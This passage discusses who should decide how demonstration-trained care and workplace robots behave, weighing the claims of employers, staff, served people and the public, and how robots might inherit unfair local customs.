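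Teachers have less reason to exaggerate a demonstration when it is also real work, because a supervisor who moves every tray at two centimetres a second will finish late. Contractors who will never work alongside the robot have little reason to exaggerate. The problem is therefore most likely in a workplace that uses its own staff to train a robot, because they have the most to gain from getting their way.

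### Who has a claim to decide

The employer has a strong practical claim. It pays for the robot, may be liable for accidents and can settle disagreements that would otherwise leave the robot with inconsistent instructions. Employers who write the instruction sheets already have much of this power. However, an employer benefits when a robot works faster, while someone else is served the tea it spills, so the employer's judgement about speed is not impartial.

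Workers often know things that their managers don't, such as which boxes leak. Hospital porters who share a corridor with a robot also have to live with its habits. A contractor who films chores in another country has a good claim to fair pay and to a say in how companies use the videos, but it is less clear why that contractor should decide how quickly the robot serves tea to patients.

The people the robot serves are most directly affected, but they seldom record anything. They also differ from one another. Londoño, Röfer and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Doing Right by Not Doing Wrong in Human-Robot Collaboration* that an older person might find fast movements impatient, and they worry about people who belong to a minority with "little statistical weight" in the data.

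Choosing how to combine these people's interests is itself a value judgement. Fickinger and colleagues mention two standard options, adding up everyone's benefit or looking at whoever is worst off. Suppose nine patients rate a fast handover at 8 out of 10 and a slow one at 7, while a patient with a tremor rates them at 2 and 9. The fast handover has the higher total, 74 to 72, but it leaves the worst-off patient with 2 instead of 7. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) criticises common methods for training language models because they compress everyone's preferences into a single score. A robot with one reward for the whole ward would have the same problem. If it could recognise what each patient wanted, it could be fast with nine and slow with the tenth, for a total of 81.

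The public has a claim because robots also affect people who neither own nor use them, such as visitors in a hospital corridor. A regulator can forbid something that the company, its engineers and its customers all like, as happened with Tesla's rolling stops. But laws take a long time to change, and they can't cover every small choice, such as how quickly to pour a cup of tea.

These claims are easier to reconcile if each group decides different things. The public could set limits on danger and discrimination that nobody else can waive. Patients could decide what mainly affects them, such as the speed of a handover, and the employer and staff could settle the rest. This seems better than training on a weighted average of everyone's wishes, which might satisfy nobody.

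### Unfair customs and distant majorities

One objection to following local practice is that it may be unfair. Suppose that the staff of a care home always serve meals last to residents who speak another language. A robot trained on their work could learn the same order and still pass a test of whether every tray arrived. *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* (2022), a survey, warns that robots that learn from data may reproduce human biases.

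Treating everyone identically isn't always a solution. Londoño and colleagues describe a robot that watches pairs of people tidy a table and then has to do the same with a partner. Splitting the work equally usually seems fair, but it may be unfair to a partner whose disability makes moving things slower. Reaching over to help that person could be considerate, but it could seem impatient to someone else. The robot would have to know something about its partner to behave well, so deleting all information about disability from its data could make its behaviour worse.

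Defenders of local control can reply that a distant majority may not understand what local residents need. If most care homes in a national dataset serve meals quickly, a robot trained on it may rush residents who have trouble swallowing. Staff who see these residents every day are much more likely to know they need more time to eat.

Both arguments are good, but they apply to different decisions. Local staff usually know better than outsiders how slowly a particular resident eats, but they can't reliably judge whether their own order of service is fair, because they may be used to it or benefit from it. An outside rule could therefore forbid the robot to make residents wait because of their language, and leave the pace of each meal to the home. Londoño and colleagues also favour teaching robots what to avoid, since people find it easier to recognise unfair treatment than to agree on what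 perfect fairness is.

Someone still has to notice when the robot breaks the rule. Londoño and colleagues expect statistical checks to be difficult, because a robot's movements depend so much on the situation, and they want the people around a robot to be able to tell it when it is behaving unfairly. This would help residents who never had a chance to record a demonstration. But relying on complaints would also give some residents more weight than others, because confident residents will probably complain more than shy ones, and a resident with advanced dementia may not be able to complain at all. The care home would need someone to watch how the robot treats those residents and speak up for them.
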